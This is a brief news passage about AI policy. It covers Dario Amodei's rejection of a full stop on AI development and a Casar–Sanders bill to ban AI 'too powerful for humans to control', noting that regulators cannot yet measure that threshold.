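Amodei still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful AI first. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, thinks slowing down is not enough. He and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Officials applying such a ban would need to recognise that level of power before a company reached it, and they cannot yet identify it using perplexity or any list of capabilities.
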